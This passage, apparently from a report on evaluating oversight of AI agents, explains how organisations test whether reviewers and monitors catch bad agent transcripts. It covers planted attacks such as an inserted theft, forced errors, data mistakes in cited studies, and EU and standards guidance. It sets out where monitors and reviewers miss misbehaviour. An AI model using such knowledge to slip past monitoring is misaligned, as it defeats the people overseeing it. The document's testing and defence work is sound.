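An organisation can test its pipeline on bad transcripts from past incidents, attacks staged by testers, or harmless transcripts edited to include bad behaviour. Past incidents are realistic, but somebody has already noticed them, so testing on them probably overstates how much the pipeline catches. Staged attacks are limited by what the testers can imagine. Edited transcripts may contain clumsy changes that reveal the editing.

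A useful check is to edit some transcripts in the same way as those containing attacks but keep them harmless, for instance by inserting an ordinary file operation instead of a theft. If reviewers or the monitor flag these more often than unedited transcripts, they are reacting to the editing, and the measured detection rate is too high.

Planting bad transcripts also changes what reviewers expect. In the invented test above, 29% of the transcripts are bad, and people who notice this will flag more readily than they would in daily work. Comparing arrangements at the same false alarm rate corrects for this lower threshold, but not for the extra care people take when they know they are being tested, or for the boredom of daily work, where they read harmless transcripts all week.

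The alternative is to plant transcripts in ordinary work. But if one transcript in 50 is planted, a test with 2,350 planted transcripts would take 117,500 readings, or more than a year for a team that reads 2,000 a week. A workable compromise is to compare the arrangements in a large separate test, then plant a small number of the same kinds of transcript in live work. If reviewers catch 70% in the separate test and 45% in live work, the organisation should not rely on the 70%. Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, and someone must be ready to step in before a reviewer shuts down a real agent over a planted transcript.

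### Mistakes in the data that can reverse the result

Shi and colleagues describe two mistakes they found and corrected in their own data. Answers they had collected before building their rating platform carried no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted them all as unassisted. The web-search questions therefore had an average of 7.26 unassisted answers each, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted groups. Because the researchers scored the most common answer, the larger panels had an advantage, and assistance appeared to have the opposite of its real effect. For example, if each person is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote of seven people is right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for three people.

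The other mistake made assistance look more helpful than it was. Each question about other cultures required four true-or-false judgements, and the software accepted answers in only one exact format. Unassisted raters typed their answers freely, and the software silently discarded 25.8% of them. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from raters who worked through Gemini's smaller questions, because their screen limited what they could enter. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions. More flexible software recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings.

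A table of final accuracies would not show either mistake. Before comparing results, an organisation should therefore count, for each condition, how many judgements it collected, how many it discarded and how many people judged each case. It should also record which tools reviewers used. Shi and colleagues do not know whether their raters searched the web, because most of the instructions they checked had no rule about it.

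Small choices in the analysis matter too. Xu and colleagues discovered afterwards that they had broken ties inconsistently when choosing the AI's answer and calculating its confidence, which affected 14 items. Correcting this would have changed which items belonged to their low-confidence set, so they would have needed new human data. A trial run of the whole analysis on a few dozen cases could catch such problems while they are still easy to fix.

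### What official guidance asks organisations to measure

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no test. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2028 to those covered by Annex I.

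Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is the "both" rule. It protects against false matches only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes, which the article does not require anyone to measure.

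Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist of questions, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have had training. This takes few resources, but a pipeline could pass without its reviewers catching a single error. The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. This requires expertise in running studies with people, and the results may not apply in another setting. The researchers suggest adding such a study when a checklist gives unclear results. They also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

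*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), comes closer to the standard used here. It defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and calls it misleading to assume that combining people and machines works better. It also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from an AI that was not, and others saw none. The experiment showed, as a checklist could not have, that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

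The most concrete official proposal is a "forced error" mode, described in non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to test whether the people overseeing it notice. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a forced error in real use could cause harm.

Forced errors are a quick way to measure overreliance on an AI that is rarely wrong. But they probably overstate how well reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, because its real mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, where people also struggle, while a forced error can land on an easy one. An organisation should also measure how often reviewers correct its monitor's real mistakes.

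A European standard on human oversight is in preparation, and the draft was open for public comment until October 2026 (DIN). The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards institute DIN, includes a clause of less than a page called "Testing for automation bias" and another on ways to keep reviewers of biometric matches independent. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A supplier's test cannot replace the customer's own if the customer's reviewers have different skills or less time than those the supplier tested.

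### Why results expire

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. The evidence in earlier sections suggests that both should trigger a new test. A new model may be more accurate but share more of its errors with other models, including the agent it monitors. Reviewers also change with practice. In the fact-checking study, quotations helped new raters but made no significant difference once the raters had experience. The cases change as well, and a breast-screening AI needed a new threshold after about two weeks of live use.

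Test cases also become less useful over time, because reviewers may remember them and developers may train later models on them if they become public. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini might have been trained on some of their questions. An organisation should keep its planted transcripts out of training data, retire those that its reviewers have seen, and add new kinds as it learns of new incidents.

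Between full tests, an organisation can check for a large drop in detection by planting 100 bad transcripts each month. A pipeline that catches 75% of bad transcripts on average will catch between about 66 and 83 of the 100 in most months. A count of 70 is therefore no cause for concern, but a fall to 55 just after a model update would be a good reason to repeat the full test.
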